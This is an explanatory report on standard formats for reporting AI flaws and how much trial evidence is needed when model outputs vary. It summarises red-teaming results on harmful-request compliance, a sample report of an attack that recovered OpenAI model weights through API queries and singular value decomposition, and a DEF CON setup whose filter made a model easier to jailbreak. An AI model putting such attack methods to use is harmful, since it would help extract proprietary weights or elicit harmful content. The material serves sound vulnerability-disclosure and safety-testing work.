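# Standard report formats for AI flaws, and how much evidence a report needs when outputs vary

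## What is an AI flaw report, and why does varying output make it hard to write?

An AI flaw report is a structured account of an AI system behaving in a way it should not. The person who finds the flaw usually sends the report to the developer, and sometimes to a security coordinator or a public database, so that the recipient can fix the flaw, warn others or record it. The practice comes from software security, where a report normally lists the steps that trigger a bug, and the recipient repeats them and sees the same bug. With AI systems, repeating the steps often doesn't reproduce the flaw, because the same input can produce a failure on one run and acceptable behaviour on the next.

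*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) describes a case in which a language model received the same request for harmful instructions 20 times. The model refused 3 times, gave a partial answer with caveats 9 times and answered in full 8 times. If a user had reported one of the full answers, a developer who tried the request once, under one of the same settings, would have had a 40% chance of seeing a full answer and a 15% chance of seeing a refusal, which would show no sign of the reported flaw.

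Larsen chose that request to illustrate instability, so it is an extreme case. Four small models each responded 20 times to each of 876 harmful requests. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of response. The 20 runs combined four settings with five random seeds (the numbers that start a random number generator), so some of the spread comes from the changing settings rather than chance.

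Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, held the settings fixed and asked five models 313 harmful questions without trick wording, 10,000 times per question. One question asked how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave one answer per question and always took the most likely next word, 1.6% of the questions drew a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers per question, 74.0% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

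Some of that rise may be measurement error, because an automated judge labelled the outputs, and even an accurate judge will mislabel a few out of 10,000. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe a large version of this problem in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 harmful requests 100 times each. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases recorded at least one success on every request. A second judge, which also rated how specific and convincing the answers were, recorded at least one success on half of the requests; some of the other outputs were incoherent or off topic. But in the study's baseline test, the second judge recorded no successes on the same requests, so one refusal is weak evidence that a flaw is absent, at least in small models like these. Larsen leaves open whether larger models are as inconsistent.

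### How a language model produces its output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. This draw is called sampling, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that it is the ordinary reason ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question. The chosen token joins the text, and the next step starts from the longer text, so early draws strongly affect the rest of the answer. An answer that opens with "Sure" tends to continue quite differently from one that opens with "Sorry", and a single draw can determine whether the model complies with a borderline request or refuses it.

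Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities. Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course glossary, gives an example with three candidate words. At a temperature of 1 their chances are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At 0.5 they become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at 2 they become 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. Dividing every score by the same number keeps the words in the same order, but the third word is more than ten times as likely at 2 as at 0.5. If that word opened a forbidden answer, a reporter testing at one of these temperatures and a developer testing at the other would measure very different rates for the same flaw.

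In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed across five seeds rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at a temperature of 1. But higher temperatures did not produce more harmful answers. Full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, possibly because the output had become less coherent and was no longer relevant to the request.

Output often varies even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token and should in theory produce the same text every time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told users in documentation from early 2025 that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0.0. Thinking Machines, an AI company, traces most of this variation to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server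 processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a busy server can produce slightly different scores from a quiet one. Occasionally the difference changes which token scores highest, and the two texts diverge from that point. Whoever runs the server can rewrite the computation so that batch size doesn't affect the result, but an outside reporter can neither do this nor see the load.

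How much varying output matters depends on what the report claims. At a temperature of 0, Larsen got five identical answers for 73.4% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% of requests to another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Yet the label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed for only 9.2% of requests to Qwen. Because the wording varied far more often than the label, a report claiming that exact text will recur is much harder to reproduce than one claiming only that the same kind of failure will.

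Outside testers may not be able to set the temperature to 0. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, along with two related settings that limit which tokens the model can sample. According to Real Python, a programming site, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Someone investigating a flaw in models like these cannot turn off the randomness and must rely mainly on repeating the test.

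### What a software vulnerability report takes for granted

In software security, a vulnerability is a weakness that somebody can exploit to read or alter data without permission, or to knock a service out. A vulnerability report names the affected product and describes how to trigger the weakness. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder sends the report privately to the vendor and allows reasonable time for a repair before going public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites the example of researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI first, and waited 90 days before publishing.

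Three shared systems help people describe the same bug in the same terms. The non-profit MITRE Corporation manages CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a catalogue that gives each publicly known vulnerability its own identifier. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the types of weakness behind those entries, so an engineer reading an entry knows what kind of mistake to look for. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity with a number, which helps an organisation decide what to repair first. CVE dates from 1999, and the other two were formalised in the mid-2000s.

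All this assumes that a tester can tell an exploitable state from a safe one. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a form, such as a login box, and the database either returns records it should have withheld or doesn't. Some software bugs are intermittent, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two processes, and can take many attempts to trigger. But once they are triggered, the result is usually obvious. Machine-learning models, as Cattell and colleagues put it, "lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states".

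Larsen's request, for example, produced both refusals and full answers, and 9 of the 20 outputs fell somewhere in between. This variation also makes a fix hard to verify. A software vendor can test a patch by repeating the reported steps and checking that the attack now fails. But if the model refused Larsen's request after a patch, that would prove very little, because the unpatched model already refused 3 times in 20.

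The existing catalogues contained few such cases by 2024. Cattell and colleagues counted two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. A security firm found a way past the machine-learning malware detector made by Cylance, an antivirus company. CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a note about it, but the finding never received a CVE entry. Many complaints about AI, such as biased output, fall outside the definition of a vulnerability.

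### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident

A wider set of terms has grown up to cover those complaints. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a paper on an open-source reporting system of that name, define four:

- A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a policy, explicit or implicit, on safety, security or other unwanted effects of using the system. It is the broadest of the four terms. A flaw need not involve malice, and it need not have caused harm yet.
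- A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers commonly use this word.
- A vulnerability has the same wording as a hazard. It is the usual word among security professionals for threats to software.
- An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

A model has a flaw if it sometimes explains how to write a bank-fraud email, and an incident occurs if a criminal uses that explanation to empty somebody's account.

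Cattell and colleagues proposed the term "flaw" for AI in 2024, and its definition has since shifted. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. Intent is the system's stated purpose, and scope is the limits of its intended operation, including its known weaknesses. Both belong in the model card, a document that a developer publishes alongside a model, so under this definition whether an output is a flaw depends on what the developer wrote. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which had an extensive card, with Mistral's base model, which developers were meant to build into other systems and which had a sparse card. The same behaviour could be reportable in one model and not in the other.

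The 2026 definition ties a flaw to policy, which may be implicit. If a developer has published little about a model, there may be no stated intent for an output to contradict, and a reporter can still argue that the output breaks an expectation any such system ought to meet. But the reporter and developer may first have to agree on what the unwritten policy is.

### When a mistake is not yet a flaw

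Cattell and colleagues argue that not every bad output should count as a defect, because everyone expects machine-learning systems to make mistakes. This adds to the problem of varying output. Their example is a spam filter, whose users know that it will sometimes let spam through. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use to the vendor, who may add the email to the training data and change nothing else. Even thousands of missed emails may not change much. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way around the filter, since the vendor may then have to change how the system operates as well as retrain it.

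Something close to this happened with an email filter from the security company Proofpoint, the subject of one of the two CVE entries that Cattell and colleagues counted. The filter exposed its scores, and an attacker could collect enough of them to build a copy of the model and learn from it how to get messages through. The remedy was to limit the information the filter gave out, since retraining it on missed emails would not have stopped attackers from copying the model.

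The argument is more exact when the developer states an error rate. In one of the sample model card statements from Cattell and colleagues, the developer promises that a malware detector will miss no more than 10% of malicious files, measured over all the data of a customer with more than 100 devices. One missed file is consistent with that promise. To show a flaw, a reporter would need enough files, chosen without bias, to establish that the true miss rate is above 10%.

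Cattell and colleagues do not ask for such numbers for every flaw. Some outputs are unacceptable to a developer even once, while other problems appear only in a mass of data, and they think people have to judge individually where each case falls between these extremes. They also note that either side could abuse a statistical standard. A reporter could make a sound system look biased by picking out the worst examples. A vendor could dismiss a valid report by claiming that the system is performing within its normal limits, which nobody outside the company can check. They propose an independent panel that hears appeals and can look at the vendor's confidential data.

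Unlike the spam filter, which makes mistakes on some emails but would normally give the same email the same verdict twice, a language model varies both across inputs and from run to run on the same input. Angell and colleagues treat these as separate axes of safety testing, and observe that existing work has concentrated on finding inputs that cause harm while taking only one or a few outputs for each. A flaw report therefore has to address both how many inputs cause the failure and how often each of them does.

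### From the 2024 framework to FLARE-AI

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the main proposals as steps in a single effort that began with a call for legal protection for good-faith AI researchers. Avijit Ghosh worked on both the 2024 framework and FLARE-AI.

- 2024: Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee publish their framework for coordinated flaw disclosure.
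- August 2024: hundreds of testers try out the ideas at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.
- 2025: a larger group of researchers publishes a template for flaw reports from outside parties.
- July 2026: FLARE-AI opens as a public demonstration that turns one submission into a report for many recipients, though at launch only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it directly.

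## What do existing forms and proposed formats ask for?

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents before they built FLARE-AI. They sorted the information these forms request into 29 categories, none of which is the number of trials. The closest are prevalence (how widespread or frequent the problem is), instructions for reproducing the problem, and supporting evidence. Nothing in the survey suggests that any of the forms prompts for a count such as "it failed 8 times out of 20", though a reporter can type one into a free-text box.

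The survey covered the most widely discussed reporting systems, four of which belong to AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI take vulnerability reports through HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two companies that handle reports from outside researchers and often pay for them. OpenAI also has a separate form for harmful content, and Google runs its own reward programme. Three belong to security organisations: CERT, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and MITRE, whose ATLAS project catalogues attacks on AI. The other five are AVID (the AI Vulnerability Database), AIID (the AI Incident Database), AIAAIC (a public repository of AI incidents and controversies), Mozilla's reward programme 0DIN, and a framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The OECD framework was not yet a public form, although some countries, including the Netherlands, used it to share information internally.

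Longpre and colleagues read the forms between July 2025 and January 2026 and counted the fields in each form and how many of the 29 categories it covered. Some counts are ranges because some fields appear only after particular answers.

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Categories covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | 9 | 10 | 9 |
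| AIAAIC | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| OpenAI (content) | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | 11 |
| AIID | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| CERT | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| OECD | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 7 | 29 | 21 |
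| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

A form with more fields doesn't necessarily collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form covers 11 categories of information with 7 fields, while AIID covers 9 with 19. The Bugcrowd form can presumably do this because one text box can request several things. MITRE ATLAS has nearly twice as many fields as the OECD framework but covers slightly less. FLARE-AI covers the most categories, but its developers also chose the categories.

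Most of the forms ask for the model's name and leave other details about the system to free text. The name alone is often too little for a developer to act on. Claude, for example, comes in several model families and versions, some with optional modes such as extended thinking. People also reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface (API) or other companies' products. A report that names only "Claude" could refer to any combination of these.

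Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, eight have a process for sharing them with other affected organisations, and nine have a route to publication. Only CERT and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this information is critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

### What each kind of recipient wants to know

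Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. They demonstrated early versions of FLARE-AI and asked which fields were missing or unnecessary. Some security researchers also used a prototype to report real flaws that they had found earlier. What the recipients asked for depended on what they do with a report:

- AI developers want the model, the version, the access route and the reporter's country, because legal duties differ between countries. Several also want a better way to identify the session in which the flaw appeared.
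- Security coordinators want fields that match the CVE and CWE catalogues, and they want to know which other organisations the reporter has told.
- Incident databases want links to existing public accounts of the event, in a format that their software can import.
- Bug bounty platforms want to know whether the flaw is a security problem or a wider safety problem, because some of them handle only security.
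- Child safety organisations want to know which model produced abuse material, but they don't want the form to collect the material itself, since sending it may be a crime.
- Policy and standards organisations want the jurisdiction and the type of policy violation, so that reports can fit national rules.

Longpre and colleagues record no requests about the number of trials. The session identifier partly makes up for this, because a developer can use it to find the original conversation in its logs and confirm that the failure happened, even if the model behaves well on every later attempt. But the log of one session can't show how often the failure occurs, and an identifier doesn't help when the reporter ran a downloadable model on their own computer.

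Security researchers, who mostly write reports rather than receive them, pointed out that many people may report the same flaw with slightly different prompts or outputs, and that software looking for exact copies won't recognise these reports as duplicates. They suggested comparing the meaning of reports instead. This matters even when two people use the same prompt, because the model may give them different outputs.

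Academic researchers asked for a field describing what the system should have done, alongside what it did. They also doubted that outsiders could fill in a field on the cause of a flaw, because users of a closed system usually can't tell whether the training data, the system prompt or something else caused it.

### The 2025 template

The 2025 template for flaw reports goes further than the surveyed forms, because its designers explicitly ask for evidence of how often a flaw occurs. According to Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, each report identifies the system, gives timestamps, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies that the flaw violates, and adds tags that help the recipient set priorities. The software fills in some fields on submission, and others are optional.

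When a flaw concerns a model's outputs, Longpre and Appel recommend adding "statistical validity metrics" that describe how often undesirable outputs appear "for relevant prompts". They don't set a minimum number of trials in this summary, and the wording could apply to two different measurements. Suppose one reporter runs a single prompt 20 times, another runs 20 different prompts once each, and each sees 8 failures. Both could report a frequency of 40%. The first result tells the developer that one prompt fails fairly often, while the second could come from eight prompts that fail every time or twenty that each fail some of the time. A recipient would need the number of prompts and the number of runs per prompt to know which measurement was made.

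According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre said people who find flaws usually improvise, either emailing the developer, where a report may disappear, or shaming the company on social media. Besides helping a developer reproduce a flaw, the template is meant to provide a common record that can reach every affected company, because systems with similar training data or designs often share flaws. Its designers proposed legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith and a Disclosure Coordination Center to distribute the reports. Appel said the team would also build a prototype website for submitting reports.

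A shared flaw may appear more often in one system than in another, though. A company can learn what to look for from a frequency measured on another company's model, but it still has to run its own trials to find out how often its own model fails.

### How FLARE-AI builds a report

FLARE-AI takes the reporter through eight steps. A reporter might have found that a model sometimes writes bank-fraud emails like those Angell and colleagues tested.

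Step 1 has three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic? If the reporter answers yes to the third, the site refers them to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting an ordinary submission.

The answers about harm and bad intent determine which later questions appear. They allow four combinations, which correspond to four types of report:

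| | Someone could misuse the flaw | No obvious malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident report | Real-world incident report |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability report | Hazard report |

The bank-fraud email would be classified as a vulnerability report if no one is known to have used the email. The reporter doesn't have to know the difference between a hazard and a vulnerability, because the form assigns the report type based on the reporter's answers.

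In step 2, the reporter identifies the affected system and can also enter contact details. Later steps cover the impact and the flaw itself. Longpre and colleagues moved the impact categories ahead of the detailed description so that the categories could guide what the reporter writes. The form also displays the selected product's usage policies, which can help the reporter identify a violation. Reporters who don't know which model they were using can answer "unknown".

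The six required fields are a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the categories of impact and a timestamp. The longer path has up to 30 fields, depending on the type of report. Its optional fields include:

- a session identifier, so that the developer can find the conversation in its logs;
- steps to reproduce the flaw;
- "statistical validation metrics", which Longpre and colleagues name but don't define;
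- the groups of people affected, the location and the policies violated;
- evidence files, each with its own description;
- whether the reporter has made the flaw public.

The short required path exists because long forms may discourage people from reporting. But a report on the bank-fraud email could meet every requirement with a description such as "the model wrote a convincing phishing message", without giving the exact prompt or the number of runs. If the developer tried a similar request a few times and saw only refusals, it couldn't tell whether the report was wrong, the prompt was different or the failure was rare.

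#### The machine-readable file

FLARE-AI saves the finished report in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information, so a rating of "high" might be labelled "severity". It also offers JSON-LD, which links each label to a published definition so that other organisations' software can interpret the labels. Common labels, such as author and description, come from Schema.org, a widely used public vocabulary. FLARE-AI adds its own labels for AI-specific information.

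Other organisations use different fields, and FLARE-AI has tools that convert a report into the formats used by CERT, CISA, AVID and the CVE catalogue. Conversion is easiest when each piece of information has its own field. If a reporter writes "8 out of 20" in the middle of a description, the figure stays in the text, but a database can't sort or compare reports by it until a person or program extracts it.

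#### Who receives the report

In the last step, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. It suggests the developer of any model the reporter selected, coordinators such as CERT for security flaws, and incident databases for incidents. The design lets developers receive the full technical details while incident databases receive only public information. The reporter chooses from the list, and can also download the report and send it themselves. By default, the site doesn't store the report.

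The paper describes delivery to dozens of organisations, but Zhu and colleagues explained that the demonstration that opened in July 2026 mainly produced the downloadable report and a list of suitable recipients, because few organisations were yet taking reports directly. CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) described FLARE-AI and CERT as "positioned to be links" in a national reporting chain, which refers more to their potential role than to reports already moving between them.

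There is also little evidence yet about how well the system works. The security researchers' trial sessions exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the designers corrected. But Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or helps recipients sort them faster.

### A sample report on extracting model weights

Longpre and colleagues print one complete example of a FLARE-AI report, about an attack that recovered part of OpenAI's ada and babbage models. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and its last layer multiplies that list by a table of weights to produce a score for every possible next token. The reporter recovered this table by sending many queries through OpenAI's API, which at the time returned token probabilities and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens.

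The attack works because the internal list is much shorter than the vocabulary. If the list contains 1,024 numbers, every set of scores the model produces is a mixture of the same 1,024 basic patterns. Once the attacker has collected enough sets of scores, a standard technique called singular value decomposition can count the patterns. The reporter found 1,024 patterns for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered the weights with a mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between the recovered and true values) of 10⁻⁴.

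The structured part of the file records that harm has occurred, that the flaw allows malicious use, and that an attacker needs only the ability to send queries. It lists severity as high and prevalence as uncommon. The reporter also says they intend to disclose the flaw within 1 to 30 days, and that the attack violates an implicit policy, the expectation that a company's model weights stay private.

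Several details that a developer would need are missing or unclear:

- The version field contains "GPT-3.5-Turbo". This is a product name and not a dated snapshot, so it doesn't establish exactly which model the reporter tested.
- The description discusses ada and babbage, which are different models. The recipient can't tell whether the reporter also attacked GPT-3.5-Turbo.
- The system's name is "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which groups three access routes together, although the attack depends on features of the API.
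- The evidence section contains only free text. It outlines the method and refers to code in supplementary materials, but gives no number of trials and no share of attempts that succeeded.

The missing count matters less here than it would for most flaws in a model's behaviour. OpenAI could compare the recovered weights with the real ones, and a close match would prove that the attack worked, even if the reporter had done it only once. The error figure is strong quantitative evidence, although it appears in the description and not in its own field. Because one success is enough proof, as with an ordinary software exploit, the example doesn't show how FLARE-AI would handle an intermittent failure.

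If a report on the bank-fraud email used the same fields, its only labelled statement about frequency would be "prevalence: uncommon". A developer might take that to mean the failure occurs on few runs of one prompt, on few prompts, or for few users. The optional metrics could clarify which is meant, but the printed example includes none, so a reporter using it as a model wouldn't learn what to enter.

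### AVID records the strength of the evidence

AVID's format is the closest of the existing schemas to one designed for varying behaviour. AVID's *Database* distinguishes a report, which documents one concrete occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a failure that recurs. It also sorts reports into four types, in increasing order of quantitative evidence:

1. An Issue is a qualitative evaluation of one sample or a handful of samples.
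2. An Advisory is a qualitative evaluation of several incidents.
3. A Measurement includes data and a metric.
4. A Detection is a Measurement that exceeds a set threshold or meets a statistical test.

This lets a reporter submit a single bad output without presenting it as a measured pattern. In AVID's database documentation, *Auxiliary classes* describes a metrics section that can hold a measurement's name, its result, and the threshold or statistical test used to decide whether the result is serious.

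The records vary in how much they disclose. One record from AVID (2026) covers rnj-1-instruct, an Essential AI model that the tester accessed through Together AI. The tester used garak, an automated scanner that sends a model large numbers of test prompts. The record names the detector that judged the outputs and lists 95 passes out of 256 attempts, with a score of 37.1, which is the percentage of passes. If a pass means that the model resisted, the attack succeeded 161 times, or 62.9% of the time. But the text above the table describes the figures as a count of failures, so a reader who doesn't know the scanner might conclude that the attack succeeded 37.1% of the time. It is also unclear from the record whether the tester used 256 prompts once each or repeated a smaller number.

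Another record from AVID (2026) compares seven models on one jailbreak, an input designed to get past a model's safety training. It gives the temperature, 0.7, which the garak record omits, but it reports only a score for each model and not the number of trials. The only scores that appear are 55, 64, 73 and 82, which match 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 11 as rounded percentages. A score of 82 might therefore mean that a model failed in 9 of 11 runs, or that a single output contained 9 of the 11 points on a checklist, which are very different claims.

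Both records are labeled Measurement, so that label doesn't guarantee that a reader can find the number of trials. Of the first 175 records that AVID numbered for 2026, 105 are Measurements and none is a Detection, the type that requires a threshold or test. Another 58 are Advisories drawn from CVE entries. These mostly describe conventional bugs in the software around AI models, such as missing permission checks, and a developer can usually reproduce them by following the steps.

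Majumdar writes in *What's New in AVID* that the 2026 update added 277 reports, many from automated tools such as garak. AVID can now import these tools' results directly. Scanners such as garak count their own attempts, so their results can include a total without extra work from the reporter. The update also includes an AI agent that drafts a report from a single web address, because almost all of AVID's early contributors disliked filling in the long form. The agent can record a trial count only if the page contains one.

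AVID has stopped adding new vulnerabilities for now because experts have not agreed on a definition of an AI vulnerability. New submissions remain reports even when a failure has recurred many times, so the database does not yet do much to separate recurring failures from single occurrences.

### OECD, MITRE ATLAS and the planned ISO standard

Some formats are for reporting harmful events, where there is less reason to ask how often a model repeats its behaviour. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out the OECD's 29 criteria for reporting AI incidents. They started with 88 candidates from four existing frameworks, kept 10 that appeared in at least three, and added 19 that covered important information missing from those 10.

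The framework has seven mandatory criteria: the title, the description, the system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The name and version of the AI system are optional, as are the steps to reproduce the incident, so a report could be complete without identifying the system. The framework's criterion for quantities covers harm, such as deaths, financial losses or the number of people affected.

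These choices fit the framework's purpose of helping governments monitor harm across countries. If a chatbot's advice injured someone, the injury happened whether or not the chatbot would repeat the advice. The choices are limiting for a developer trying to prevent another injury, who needs to know the version and how to reproduce the failure. Perset and colleagues allow organisations that adopt the framework to make more of the criteria mandatory.

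MITRE ATLAS also collects incidents, mainly attacks on AI systems. MITRE says that anyone can submit one and that a group of trusted contributors receives protected, anonymised data. According to SecurityWeek, the scheme uses STIX, a format that security teams already use to exchange threat information. Anonymising the data lets companies share attacks without damaging their reputations, but it may also remove details that another team would need to rerun the attack.

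IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) reports that MITRE deliberately limited the number of required fields to make sharing easier. A later survey by Longpre and colleagues counted 15 required fields on MITRE's ATLAS form, more than on any other form except CISA's, though 15 may still be few for a form with 53 fields in total.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner body IEC are turning the OECD framework into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870. ISO lists it as under development, with a draft prepared by a working group. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, by the project's editor, Michael Garris of MITRE, gives October 2027 as the target date. The draft it describes has 36 data elements in five categories. The largest category covers the incident and its harm.

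The draft defines an incident as an event that causes or could cause harm, so near misses count. It is meant to contain the minimum information needed to describe an incident, and doesn't specify who must report, to whom, or when. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, the British standards body's page on the original proposal, adds that the framework isn't meant to prove that an AI system caused an incident. That would require a separate investigation. The standard is therefore likely to make descriptions of harm easier to compare, but it isn't designed to establish how consistently a system fails.

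### Fields for a report on varying behaviour

Most of the fields that a report on varying behaviour needs already exist in at least one format. AVID has places for trial counts and settings, the 2025 template requires reproduction steps, and FLARE-AI can hold session identifiers and evidence files. But no format in the table below has all the needed fields, and none requires a reporter to state the number of trials.

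The column for the 2025 template follows Longpre and Appel's summary. A dash means the field does not appear in the description of the format's main contents, though a reporter could still add the information as free text.

| Field | 2025 template | FLARE-AI | AVID | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the system | Required | Required | Yes | Optional |
| Exact version or snapshot | — | Version field; sample contains a product name | — | Optional free text |
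| Sampling settings | — | — | In some records | — |
| Steps to reproduce | Required | Optional | — | Optional |
| Policy violated | Required | Optional | — | — |
| Number of trials | — | Possible under optional metrics | In some records | — |
| Success rate | Recommended for flaws in outputs | Possible under optional metrics | In some Measurements | — |
| Judge of each output | — | — | In some records | — |
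| Session identifier | — | Optional | — | — |
| Supporting evidence | — | Optional files | References | Required |
| Date or time | Required | Required | Date of report | Optional date of first occurrence |

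## How can a report identify the system that was tested?

A product name identifies the model the reporter selected, but a different model may have produced the answer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs automated safety checks on every request. When a check flagged a request, the system either refused it or passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting under the Fable name. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead. Two reports of a flaw in "Fable 5" could therefore describe the behaviour of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

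*Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, by mkotlikov, describes an initially invisible safeguard that Anthropic used to limit the model's help with building frontier language models. The system could alter the prompt, shift the model's internal activity or apply a small set of extra weights without notifying the user. A tester who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model was incapable of the task or the safeguard had interfered. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised on 11 June and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

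According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude's website now shows a notice when the model switches and labels the response with the name of the model that answered. A reporter should copy that label for every answer, because the conversation stays on the less capable model after a switch unless the user changes it back. Customers who use Fable 5 through the API have to configure the fallback to another model themselves, so a request that gets an answer on the website may be blocked without an answer through the API.

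### What can change the output?

The configuration is everything besides the user's input that shapes the output. A reporter can see some of it from outside and can often narrow down the rest.

| Part | Can an outsider see it? | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot (a fixed, dated version of the model) | Usually on an API; often not on a website | The exact identifier, or the name on screen and "snapshot unknown" |
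| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | Only if the tester wrote it or the operator publishes it | The full text, or "unknown", plus any custom instructions the user added |
| Sampling settings | On many APIs; rarely on a website | The values sent, or "unknown, no setting offered" |
| Reasoning mode (how long the model works before answering) | Usually | The level, and whether it was the default |
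| Tools, such as web search | Usually the names, but not always what they returned | Which were on, and any results shown |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Usually whether it is on, but not always what the model received | On or off; new or continued conversation; any long pauses |
| Input and output filters | Rarely, unless a notice appears | The wording of any notice or refusal, or "unknown" |
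| Access route | Yes | Website, app, API or another company's product, with its version |
| Region | The tester's own country, but not the server's location | Country, any VPN, and "server location unknown" |
| Date and time | Yes | Start and end of testing, with the time zone |

The date matters even when the model stays the same, because a company can change the product around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code, its programming tool, in March and April 2026:

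- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed the change on 7 April after users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent.
- On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
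- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of responses. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

None of these changes affected the API, so a developer who tried to reproduce a Claude Code complaint by sending the same prompt to the same model through the API could easily have found nothing wrong. The 26 March bug would also have disappeared if the reporter had started a new session to check it. For a long conversation, the report needs the whole transcript with timestamps, since the last prompt alone may not include the cause.

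Some changes happen on the servers, where an outsider can't see them. InfoQ (2025) describes three bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another corrupted output on one type of server. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, and each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on each. A reporter couldn't have named the hardware, but the exact time of the request would have helped Anthropic work out which server handled it.

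### The WildGuard filter at DEF CON

A filter's effect depends on what the surrounding software does when the filter detects a problem. At the DEF CON trial in August 2024, participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had combined it with WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful prompts and responses.

In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) explain that they had expected the combined system to refuse every time WildGuard detected harm. Instead, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse. OLMo still wrote the reply, so the user saw a refusal only if OLMo followed those instructions. This made the system more permissive than they had expected and easier to jailbreak.

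Participants couldn't see this setting, and the organisers discovered its effect only while processing reports. Many reports reflected it directly or indirectly. A developer who read them as reports about OLMo alone might have retrained the model when changing the software would have been enough. Someone who downloaded OLMo and ran it without WildGuard would also have been testing a different system under the same name.

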